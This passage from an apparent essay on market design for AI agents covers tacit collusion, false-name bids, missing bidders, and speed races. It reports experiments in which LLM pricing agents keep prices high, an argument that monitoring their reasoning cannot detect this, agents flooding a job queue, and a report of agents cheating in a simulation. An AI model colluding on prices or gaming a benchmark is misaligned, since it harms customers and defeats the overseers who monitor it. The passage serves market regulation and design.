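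The market with one seller of each model looks much better, but it is weak evidence for diversity in general. It was the only market with more than two models, and one of them, GPT-5 nano, kept changing its prices. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT-5 nano, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. GPT-5 nano's erratic pricing may therefore have kept prices low, and a market of three steadier models might have behaved differently.

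Experiments that pair a language model with other kinds of software also disagree. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired its language model with a Q-learning seller, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price one step after each sale and lowered it one step after each round without a sale. The model matched the rule's price from round 3, both sellers kept making sales, and by round 21 both were charging the highest price the market allowed. That was a single run, but it shows that a mixed market can end at the maximum price. A marketplace operator can rarely choose which models its sellers use.

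### High prices without threats

Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues showed in 2024 that prices can rise far above the competitive level even when neither seller's software contains a threat. Their theoretical work, described in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), undermines two ways of detecting collusion. American law has traditionally looked for an explicit agreement, and a regulator might instead look for punishment of price cuts, which Calvano's algorithms used.

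Suppose one customer a day will pay up to £10 and buys from whichever seller is cheaper. Prices are in whole pounds, and the goods cost nothing to supply. Ana's software learns from experience which price earns the most. Ben's software charges either £10 or £5 each day, chosen at random with equal probability, whatever Ana charges. If Ana charges £4, she sells every day and earns £4. If she charges £9, she sells only on the days Ben charges £10, but she averages £4.50 a day. Her software therefore learns to charge £9. Ben then sells only on the days he charges £5, and averages £2.50 a day.

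Customers pay £7 on average. If the two sellers competed as usual, the price would fall to £1 and each would earn 50p a day. Ben could briefly earn more by charging £8 every day, but Ana's software would learn to charge £7, and the price would keep falling. The coin prevents this by making a high price Ana's best choice.

The theorem is much more general. Ana can use any algorithm that, over time, does about as well as the best fixed price would have. Ben only has to earn at least as much as he would by pricing at random.

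Ana and Ben would not be breaking a rule against threats or messages. Ben's prices don't depend on what Ana does, the two exchange no messages, and Ana picks her most profitable price. A regulator could instead look for prices that stay far above the competitive level, but would need to know the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices.

Some of the experiments fit this account. In Lee's markets, sellers rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini sellers that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of a learning algorithm called UCB kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the maximum price. UCB learns only from its own profits, so neither copy could have been deliberately punishing the other.

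Reading the AI agents' written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that this monitoring can't detect collusion even when the reasoning is an accurate account of why an agent chose its price. For example, Ana's software could accurately report that it chose £9 because that price had earned the most.

### Hiding rivals' prices

The FCC hid bidders' names to make retaliation harder, and a marketplace might hide sellers' prices from their rivals for the same reason. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, hiding the rival's past prices from one of two DeepSeek sellers lowered the average price from 1.80 to 1.58. With GPT-5-mini sellers, the average price fell by the same amount, from 2.31 to 2.09, but stayed above the monopoly price.

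Bichler and colleagues hid each AI seller's prices from the other, which roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Giving the sellers a summary of past rounds instead of the full record had a similar effect. When the researchers combined these two changes and had each seller choose a spread of prices for 50 rounds at a time, the average price was only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

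Hiding prices from only one seller worked less well. That seller could still learn from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its better-informed rival kept returning to them. The market price averaged 0.26 near the end, compared with 0.36, the maximum, when both sellers could see prices. The competitive level was at most about 0.13, so hiding prices from one seller helped but did not restore competition. Each result comes from one run.

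Shops can't hide their prices from rivals, because customers need to see them. Restrictions are more practical for information that firms would not otherwise publish. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, targeted the use of competitors' non-public data.

### How much AI agents should know about each other

Hiding information can also prevent good trades, as it did with Erika's piano. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information AI agents need, using ten models that included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents did not set prices repeatedly, so the results don't measure tacit collusion.

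In one test, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least the asking price. Some groups knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, while others knew the exact figures.

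Exact figures often led to worse outcomes than rankings. Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains with rankings and 64% with exact figures. Grok 4.7 fell from 97% to 62%, and GPT-5.1 from 99% to 91%. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If both know this, the seller may ask for 90 while the buyer offers 50, and they miss a trade that would have benefited both. With exact figures, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers offered less in nine.

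Exact figures helped more when the agents had trouble finding a good deal. In a test where two agents swapped two kinds of goods, exact figures raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72% to 86% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. With ten kinds of goods, which allowed many more possible swaps, nine of the ten models did better with exact figures.

A marketplace operator might therefore collect the exact figures itself and tell the agents only what they need. Erdogan and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which a mediator proposed deals for both sides to accept. It achieved nearly all the possible gains when it had full information, but the researchers gave it the true values. In a real market it would have to ask the agents, who would have the same reasons as Erika and Peter to shade their answers.

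### Telling AI agents not to collude

Changing the agents' instructions can change prices a lot. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how, the price charged by two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04. The sellers had overreacted, because 1.04 is far below the competitive price of 1.47 and barely covers the cost of 1.00. Few businesses would keep using an agent that set prices this low.

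Other studies found weaker effects. *Faithful yet Collusive* compared two prompts on nine models, scoring each round on an index where 0 is the competitive level. With more competitive wording, the 75th percentile of GPT-5's scores fell from 1.02 to 0.48, but its usual price level changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above the competitive level in over 98% of rounds under both prompts. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Firms in that study chose quantities instead of prices, which may partly explain the difference.

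Even an effective instruction against collusion helps only if the seller puts it in the prompt. The seller profits from high prices, so it has little reason to include one, and a regulator can't easily check whether it did. Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act also showed that a model's knowledge of the law may not be enough to prevent collusion.

### Whether small simulated markets exaggerate the danger

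These simulations leave out much of what disrupts real cartels. Costs are often identical, demand is steady, no new firms enter, and the same few sellers meet for hundreds of rounds. The AI agents have little to think about except profit. In Vending-Bench, they may also have treated the task as a game, since *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says they knew they were in a simulation. The best support for this objection comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, in which four patient DeepSeek sellers priced only 11% above the competitive level, and a group of five priced only 3% above it and never settled.

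Those two percentages probably understate the problem, because they use the competitive price for two sellers, and competition between more sellers should lower that price. With Lee's demand settings, which give almost the same two-seller benchmarks, the competitive price is 1.33 for four sellers and about 1.31 for five. The four sellers' prices were about 23% above their competitive price, and the five sellers' prices were about 15% above theirs.

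High prices also survived in a market designed for much fiercer competition, in which Bichler and colleagues gave every customer to the cheapest seller. Customers got only 15% of the total gains from trade when the language models saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price each round, but 95% when the models worked from summaries and could not see rivals' prices. The risk of high prices therefore depends heavily on how firms set up their AI agents, and a realistic market doesn't automatically remove it.

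Some real markets are as small as the simulated ones. The German petrol stations competed in pairs, and their margins rose in a market with real customers and changing costs. But their software was not a language model, and language models have been setting prices for too short a time to produce comparable public data. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. A large online marketplace could measure the effect by letting AI agents set prices in a random half of its product categories and comparing profit margins there with those in the other half.

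## Missing rivals, false names and identical agents

Firms in a cartel could compete but choose not to. Competition can also be too weak because the designer miscounted the participants. Some rivals may never turn up, and one bidder may pose as two. With AI agents, many participants may also all make the same choice.

### Bidders who stay away

In 2000 the Netherlands and Switzerland copied the auction format that had just raised a record sum for mobile-phone licences in Britain. Bidding was open, and each bidder could win only one licence. Britain was selling five licences and had four established operators, so at least one newcomer was certain to win. Nine newcomers bid.

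The Netherlands had five licences and five established operators. A licence was worth more to a firm that already had customers and a network, so in an open auction such a firm could always outbid a newcomer. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) reports that the strongest potential newcomers, such as Deutsche Telekom, partnered with established operators instead of bidding against them, which left Versatel, a weak firm, as the only newcomer in the auction.

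Versatel quit after Telfort, an established operator, threatened to sue it for damages if it kept bidding. The government did nothing about the threat. Excluding Telfort would have left five bidders for five licences and ended the auction at once. The sale raised less than €3 billion, although the government had forecast almost €10 billion.

Switzerland had nine interested bidders for four licences. One company gave up after hiring bidding consultants and learning how little chance it had in an open auction. The government also let firms combine their bids at the last minute, and in the week before the auction the number of bidders fell from nine to four. The government then postponed the sale for a month and tried to change the rules, but the four remaining bidders argued successfully that it had to keep to the original rules. They paid 2.5% more than the reserve price, or about a fiftieth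 of what the government had once hoped for.

Telecom shares were falling that year, but the missing bidders seem to have mattered more. When the fifth bidder left, the share price of Swisscom, one of the four remaining bidders, jumped. Roland Meeks's analysis of the jump suggests that investors now expected the winners to pay 570 euros less per head of population, with a margin of error of 320 euros either way. Even the low end of that range is more than ten times what the winners actually paid.

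A strong bidder can also talk its rivals into staying away. Before a 1995 sale of mobile licences, Pacific Telephone, California's local telephone company, announced that anyone who took California from it would never make money there. It hired a prominent auction theorist to explain why to the rest of the industry. When nobody is sure what a licence is worth, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. A firm that outbids a better-informed rival has particular reason to worry that it has overpaid. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per head. Chicago looked like a less valuable market, but its licence sold for $31 per head because the main local telephone company there could not bid.

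### What another bidder is worth

Suppose a seller holds a second-price auction for one item, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the values of *n* bidders divide that range into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the second-highest value averages (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). Expected revenue is therefore 1/3 with two bidders and 1/2 with three.

Now suppose that the seller has only two bidders but sets a reserve price of *r*. Three things can happen:

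- Both values are above *r*, with probability (1 − *r*)². The price then averages *r* + (1 − *r*)/3.
- Only one value is above *r*, with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). That bidder pays *r*.
- Neither is above *r*, with probability *r*², and the item goes unsold.

Expected revenue is highest when *r* is 1/2, where it equals 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. The same reserve is best for any number of bidders:

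| Bidders | Expected revenue without a reserve | With a reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Three | 1/2 | 17/32 |

A third bidder is thus worth more to the seller than the best reserve price. Jeremy Bulow and Klemperer proved in 1996 that, under fairly general conditions, adding one bidder always raises expected revenue more than setting the best reserve does, provided the bidders are alike. But a reserve is a good safeguard when few bidders appear. It adds 1/4 to expected revenue with one bidder and only 1/32 with three. The Swiss sale had four bidders for four licences, so it had no more competition than a one-bidder auction, and the government had set its reserve far too low.

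Small costs can keep bidders away. Before they learn their values, three bidders can each expect to gain 1/12. If preparing a bid costs slightly more than that, one of them will stay out and revenue will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The effect is stronger when one bidder has an advantage. Glaxo offered £9 billion for the drug company Wellcome in 1995, and Roche considered offering £11 billion. But Wellcome was worth a little more to Glaxo than to anyone else, and bidding would have cost tens of millions of pounds. Roche never bid, and Glaxo bought Wellcome for £9 billion.

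Sealed bids can encourage weaker firms to enter. In 2001 Denmark had four licences and four established operators, much like the Netherlands, but Denmark used sealed bids and kept the number of bidders secret. A newcomer entered and displaced one of the four. Revenue was 95 euros per head, almost double what most analysts had expected. Hong Kong planned a similar sale at about the same time, but its operators lobbied for an open auction, and only four firms entered for four licences. One success isn't much evidence, and Klemperer was not a neutral judge of it because the Danish designers had read his advice.

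Secrecy about the number of bidders probably mattered. Britain sold regional television franchises by sealed bid in 1991 and required detailed programming plans for each region. The only bidder for the Midlands worked out that nobody else had prepared a plan, and won by bidding a twentieth of a penny per head. Several other regions sold for £9 to £16 per head.

A badly chosen reserve price can keep a competitor out of the market. In 2000 Turkey sold two telecom licences one after the other, and set the reserve for the second at the price paid for the first. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a firm with no competitor, but only 40 to each of two competing firms. A firm that pays 50 for the first licence makes the second too expensive for anyone else, and gains 50 by having the market to itself. One Turkish bidder did this, and the second licence went unsold. The government then considered other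 ways to sell it, but Klemperer points out that bidders who see a seller abandon its reserve price may not believe the next one.

### Bids that cost nothing to abandon

Designers who want more bidders can make it too easy to take part. In 1993 Australia sold two satellite-television licences by sealed bid. Each winner had paid only US$341 to enter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993). *Auction Design for the Real World*, by the auction designer Preston McAfee, notes that bidders left no deposits and could submit many bids, then withdraw the high ones.

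Two little-known companies, Hi Vision and Ucom, won with bids of A$212 million and A$177 million. The Independent reported that people had generally expected A$60 million to A$90 million. Neither company paid by the deadline, so the government turned to the next-highest bid. The journalist Mark Lewyn says Ucom defaulted on one bid after another until it reached one just above its closest rival's. The price of the licence fell from US$152 million to US$84 million. Lewyn says Ucom never intended to pay the higher amount, but the two companies said they couldn't raise the money.

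A bid that the bidder can abandon is an option to buy. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and bidders find out which only after the auction. A firm that has to honour its bid will offer at most 50. A firm that can walk away by giving up a deposit of 5 will offer up to 95, because at that price it is equally likely to gain 5 or lose 5. The auction therefore favours firms that can escape their promises, for example by going bankrupt.

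Australia began to require a 5% deposit. On a bid of US$152 million, that is US$7.6 million, which is small compared with the US$68 million gap between the highest price and the final one. A bidder would lose another 5% each time it defaulted on the way down, but it would still profit if it defaulted in a few large steps. Australia's 1996 rules for selling part of the 500 MHz band included a separate penalty for withdrawing a bid (Federal Register of Legislation, 1996).

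AI agents can overload a system that charges nothing for requests, even without meaning to cheat. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. A fee of a hundredth of a cent per request would have added about $2 to the cost of each job. This would give an agent a reason to ask less often if its objective includes keeping costs down.

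### One bidder under two names

Small fees are less effective against a bidder who uses extra names to win. This is a particular weakness of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items. Each bidder states what every combination of items is worth to it. The seller chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value, and charges each winner for what the others lose because it takes part:

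payment = best total value for the others without this winner − total value the others actually get

With one item, this is just the second-highest bid. Honesty is again each bidder's best choice, provided that each has only one identity.

Suppose a seller has two items. X values the pair at 10, Y values it at 9, and neither has any use for a single item. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays 9. But if Y opens a second account and bids 9 for one item under each name, those bids total 18, so Y's two identities win.

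Without the first identity, the best allocation would give X the pair, worth 10. When the first identity takes part, the others get 9, the second identity's stated value. The first identity therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1, and so does the second. Y gets a pair worth 9 for a total of 2, and the seller earns 7 less than before. If Y bids 10 under each name, it pays nothing.

The trick can lose Y money. If an honest third bidder offers 8 for either item, each of Y's identities displaces that bidder and pays 8. Y then pays 16 for a pair worth 9. So false names are safest for a bidder who knows who else is bidding.

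If Y's two identities were two people who each valued one item at 9, it would be correct for them to win. The bids would be the same in both cases, so the seller can't use them to tell whether the identities are false. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction of this kind can always choose the most valuable allocation and also remove every gain from false names.

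The example also shows that an extra bidder can reduce the seller's revenue. With only X and Y's first identity present, X would win and pay 9. Adding the second identity cuts revenue to 2. The seller could prevent this by selling the items only as a pair, but then couldn't serve two people who each want one.

### Many agents, one decision

Agents with different owners can also act as if they were one. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

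Using many agents can help much less when they all try the same thing. If ten agents each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If all ten make the same attempt, the chance is still 20%.

Similarity among bidders can help or hurt the seller in an auction. Three agents that value an item at exactly 0.8 will push the price up to 0.8. But suppose ten agents are deciding whether to enter an auction in which only three can expect to profit. People would probably guess differently about how many others will enter, so a few would take part. Ten copies of the same agent with the same information might all decide that the auction is too crowded, and the seller would get no bids.

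Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all do it. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a lone betrayer earns 5. Two copies that always choose alike can never earn the 5, so a copy that understood this would cooperate. Cooperation would be welcome on a shared project, but among competing sellers it would help keep prices high.

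Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it is. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. A designer could increase variety by using several models or different instructions, although mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's experiments. Anthropic also suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on good practice. Such a forum seems sensible for a job queue but risky for a market, where agents could use it to fix prices.

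### Agents of unequal skill

Even when the designer counts the participants correctly, some may have much better agents than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade for 69 employees, who listed more than 500 of their own belongings and services. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained in a chat channel without consulting the employees again. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

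Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and did not know which model they had. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, whereas a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set.

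The employees barely noticed the difference and rated the deals equally fair whichever model made them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods, and both models are now old, so the gap between models may differ in other settings.

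The Swiss bidder that hired consultants learned that it was too weak and left. A person with a weak AI agent may keep trading at bad prices without knowing it. A marketplace can limit this by choosing rules under which skill matters less. In a second-price auction, a weak agent can do as well as the best one by bidding its owner's true value. But this requires several buyers for each item. A single buyer and a single seller, like Peter and Erika with the piano, still have to bargain.

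### Counting AI agents

To stop false-name bids, a marketplace has to know which accounts belong to the same bidder. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib explain in *How to Count AIs* why this is hard. An AI agent can copy itself, pass work to agents from other companies and disappear when the job is done. Its model, instructions and memory can change while it works.

They distinguish thin identification, which links each action to a responsible person, from thick identification, which sorts AI agents into units that each pursue a consistent set of goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change how Betty behaves. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both, as if they were one person.

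The auction should treat Y's two identities as one bidder, and thin identification is enough for this because both accounts can be traced to Y. Two copies of Claude that bid for different owners should usually count as two bidders. But thin identification can't help a seller when ten honest owners' copies all stay out of the auction.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. An agent would need a digital key to act for the A-corp, and could give its helpers narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would record the owners and let others check an agent's permissions almost instantly. The agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power, so they would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals.

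One owner could still set up fifty A-corps. The article argues that registration and capital costs would discourage this, and notes that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain little from this, whereas Y gained 7 from a single extra name. A bidder who pays $200 to register a name and uses it in a thousand auctions pays only 20 cents per auction.

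A limit on each owner would therefore work better than a limit on each A-corp. The registry would make this possible, but the auctioneer might need special access to it, because an agent's credentials would not normally reveal its owner to the other party. An owner could get around the limit by paying friends to register in their own names. The limit would still make false names harder to obtain, because finding a willing accomplice is much more difficult than copying an AI agent.

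Another option is not to let copies become separate participants. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market with eight customers and 16 providers, in which each provider made one copy of its planning skill. The market had 40 participants when each copy counted as a new supplier, or as a successor that shared its original's duties. It had 24 when the copies were only licensed capacity, and temporary workers without accounts did the jobs. The work was identical in all three cases, so the number of participants depended on the rules. The simulation did not test incentives, but the licensing rule would suit an auction, because a copy without an account can't bid under its own name.

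A marketplace that can't verify owners has to rely on financial deterrents. Refundable deposits make it expensive to abandon bids, and each extra bid ties up more money, even if agents can easily copy themselves. Deposits would still be useful with A-corps, because the article favours limited liability, and without deposits an A-corp with few assets could default as cheaply as Ucom did. But deposits don't stop Y, whose two identities pay what they owe and get their deposits back.

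A non-refundable fee would have to reach 4.5 per name to deter Y, who could otherwise bid 10 under each name and get a pair worth 9 for nothing. X gains only 1 by winning honestly, so any fee above 1 would drive it out. A reserve price avoids this problem because the seller doesn't need to know who the bidders are. With a reserve of 4 per item, Y would pay at least 8, and X could still take part. But the seller needs a rough idea of what the items are worth, and will sometimes fail to sell an item that somebody wanted.

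## Races for speed among automated bidders

An AI agent can also gain an advantage over its rivals by acting faster. The closest precedents are search advertising and stock trading, where software has been bidding for decades. In both, rules that let bidders react at any moment led them to compete on speed.

### Bidding robots in keyword auctions

In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, began auctioning the ad spaces beside search results. The highest bidder for a keyword got the top space, the next highest got the second, and so on. Each advertiser paid its own bid each time someone clicked its ad, and could change that bid at any time.

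Bids in these auctions never stabilized. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why with an example of two advertisers. Suppose a click is worth $0.80 to Ana and $0.60 to Ben, the minimum bid is $0.05, and there is room for both ads.

1. Ben bids $0.60, so Ana bids $0.61 and takes the top space.
2. Ben can't profitably outbid her, and any bid will get him the second space, so he drops to $0.05.
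3. Ana now needs only $0.06 to stay on top, so she drops too.
4. Ben bids $0.07, Ana bids $0.08, and they climb a cent at a time until Ana reaches $0.61. Then Ben drops to $0.05 again.

Overture offered software that bid automatically for advertisers who gave it a maximum price. On a graph, the bids formed a sawtooth pattern, rising slowly and then dropping suddenly. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords in data from 2002 and 2003.

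The cycle put Ana on top only about half the time, although the top space was worth more to her. It could also cost Overture money. If there is only one space and the price stays at each step from $0.05 to $0.60 for an equal time, Overture averages $0.325 a click, while a second-price auction would bring in $0.60.

Revenue can fall further when one bidder is faster than the rest. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) gives an example with two ad spaces, where a click is worth $10 to Ana, $4 to Ben and $2 to Cleo. Ana uses a robot, while Ben and Cleo change their bids by hand once a day. Cleo bids $2. If Ben bid $3.50 for the top space, Ana's robot would outbid him almost at once, and he would pay $3.50 a click for the second space all day. He therefore bids $2.01, just enough to beat Cleo, and the robot bids $2.02. Overture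 would get no more than this even if clicks were worth far more to Ana and Ben.

Edelman and Ostrovsky used a year of bids on 1,000 leading keywords to estimate what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction with honest bidders. For keywords with at least ten bidders, it would have earned at least 7% more than it did. Across all the keywords, the same method gave an average of 34% less. Both revenue estimates are probably too low, because the method took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click, and the true value may have been higher. The evidence that Overture would have earned more is therefore strong only for popular keywords.

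### What the second-price rule fixed

In February 2002 Google introduced a different rule, which Overture later copied. Each advertiser pays one cent more than the bid below its own. Ana and Ben no longer need robots to avoid overpaying. Ana can leave her bid at $0.80, because her price falls automatically whenever Ben lowers his. Ben can leave his at $0.60 and still pay only the minimum for the second space.

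Honest bidding still isn't always best, because an advertiser can gain more from a lower space. Suppose the top space gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199, and clicks are again worth $10, $4 and $2 to the three advertisers. If everyone bids honestly, Ana gets the top space at $4 a click and gains 200 × $6 = $1,200 an hour. If she bids $3 instead, she gets the second space at $2 a click and gains 199 × $8 = $1,592.

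A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction would remove this problem, but it raises less money from the same bids. If the second space gets 100 clicks an hour, honest bids bring in $1,000 an hour under Google's rule and $800 under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves. Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines also kept the simpler rule because the alternative is hard to explain to advertisers.

In spring 2005 Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ads for ten keywords about every seven minutes for twelve days. Ads stayed on top for a median of 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo, which had bought Overture. The value of a click is unlikely to have changed so often, but Edelman and Ostrovsky couldn't see the bids, so the changes may have had technical causes. Some rankings were very stable, and Travelocity held the top space for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. The new rule removed the main reason for the cycles,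 but some advertisers probably kept adjusting their bids in response to one another.

Yahoo also limited how often software could change a bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky doubted that such limits would end strategic bidding and warned that they might make collusion easier.

### Why stock traders race

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this rule makes tiny differences in speed valuable.

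Suppose a share is worth £10, and Ana's trading firm offers to buy it at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. She earns a penny from each investor who trades with her. Then public news raises the value to £10.10. Ana sends a message to cancel her old offer, while four other firms send messages to buy at £10.01 before she can cancel, which economists call sniping. All five firms are equally fast, so each has a one-in-five chance of arriving first. Ana has an 80% chance of losing 9p, even though she saw the news as soon as anyone else.

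If nine investors trade with Ana between one such jump and the next, they pay her 9p in total. She expects to lose 7.2p to snipers, so her expected profit is 1.8p. Each of the other firms has a 20% chance of winning 9p, so its expected profit is also 1.8p. If the gap between her two prices were narrower, Ana would make more by sniping than by making offers. Sniping therefore keeps the gap at 2p, at investors' expense.

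A slower firm would never win these races, so every firm has to invest in speed. When they all do, each again has a one-in-five chance of winning. In the model, firms keep joining the race until they spend the whole 9p on speed. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, but faster connections soon made it obsolete.

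### What the race costs

Ordinary exchange records leave out the messages that arrived too late, so they don't show these races. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015, including those that failed.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, which most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, and six firms won more than 80% of them. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) puts the cost of the races at 0.0042% of the amount traded, or 42p on a £10,000 trade. Ending them would cut investors' trading costs by an estimated 17%.

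Aquilina and colleagues put the worldwide total for shares at around $5 billion a year. This figure is much rougher, because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to every other exchange. It still helps explain why the race persists, since a few firms earn enough to defend the current rules and each investor loses too little to complain.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Suppose Ana's rivals are three thousandths of a second faster than she is. Their speed matters only if the news arrives in the last three thousandths of a second of the interval, which happens 3% of the time. Otherwise, she can cancel her old offer before the auction. Even when she is too late, the rivals have to bid against one another for her share. They push its price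 from £10.01 towards £10.10, so Ana loses little.

The main objection to batch auctions is that they delay prices. Aldridge points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) that no trade can reveal new information between auctions. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm with a stake in the answer, adds in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that waiting could slow the correction of wrong prices and perhaps widen the gap between buying and selling prices.

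With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which no human investor would notice. Longer intervals make delay a more serious problem. Aldridge cites a model by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu in which auctions should be held far more often than news arrives if the news comes at unpredictable times. If news arrives once a minute, holding auctions every tenth of a second still gives 600 for each piece of news.

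Taiwan's stock exchange offers the best real test, because it held auctions every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Aldridge, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the switch made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But individual investors in smaller companies lost more, and faster traders took more of the gains. Economists disagree about whether the switch made trading cheaper overall. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about Budish and colleagues' proposal, because five seconds is fifty times the interval they suggested.

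European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading. In April 2026, these auctions handled 13% of trading volume, compared with 52% for open continuous trading, according to Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026). But a 2019 review by the European regulator found that 99.9% of orders in the auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. Because the auctions took their prices from the continuous market, their growth isn't evidence that batches could replace it.

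Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the race going. Budish estimates that American exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year by selling faster connections. In a model by Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim, the first exchange to process orders in batches would attract traders and make a profit. If the others copied it, all the exchanges would lose their income from speed, so they may prefer to keep the current rules. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents would have the same incentive if it sold faster access.

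### AI agents in a job queue

The AI agents that flooded Anthropic's job system with 2.4 million requests were in a similar race, each trying to be the first to ask when a slot came free. Just 22 of their programs, each making 30 requests a second, could have sent that many in about an hour.

Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have run, so the 117 that got through don't show how much capacity the race wasted. The system may have been full the whole time. The figures do show how easy it was to join the race. Stock traders needed a $300 million cable to gain three thousandths of a second, whereas an AI agent needs only a few lines of code. A race that involves six firms in London could therefore involve every participant in a market of AI agents.

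Suppose a system can run two jobs a minute, and five agents each have one job. The jobs are worth 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 to their owners. If speed has nothing to do with a job's value, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Rule | Average value of the two jobs run | How an agent can gain an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First to ask when a slot opens | 10.8 | Ask constantly |
| Queue that holds each agent's place | 10.8 | Join early, even without a job ready |
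| Lottery every minute | 10.8 | Enter under several names |
| Auction every minute | 18 | With several jobs, bid for fewer |

A queue that holds each agent's place would probably have stopped the flood of requests, because an agent would need to ask only once. It is also the easiest of these fixes to build. But it wouldn't put urgent jobs ahead of trivial ones, and an agent might reserve places in case it needs them later.

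In the auction, the two highest bidders win and each pays 5, the highest losing bid. As in a second-price auction, an agent with one job can bid what the job is worth, and it doesn't have to watch for a free slot. But owners with more money can outbid owners whose jobs matter just as much.

Charging a price isn't enough to stop a race, since Overture's bidders paid for every click and still raced. The auction prevents a race by collecting bids for a minute before it sets the price. It also has to break ties at random, because copies of the same AI agent may well submit identical bids, and letting the earliest one win would reward speed again.

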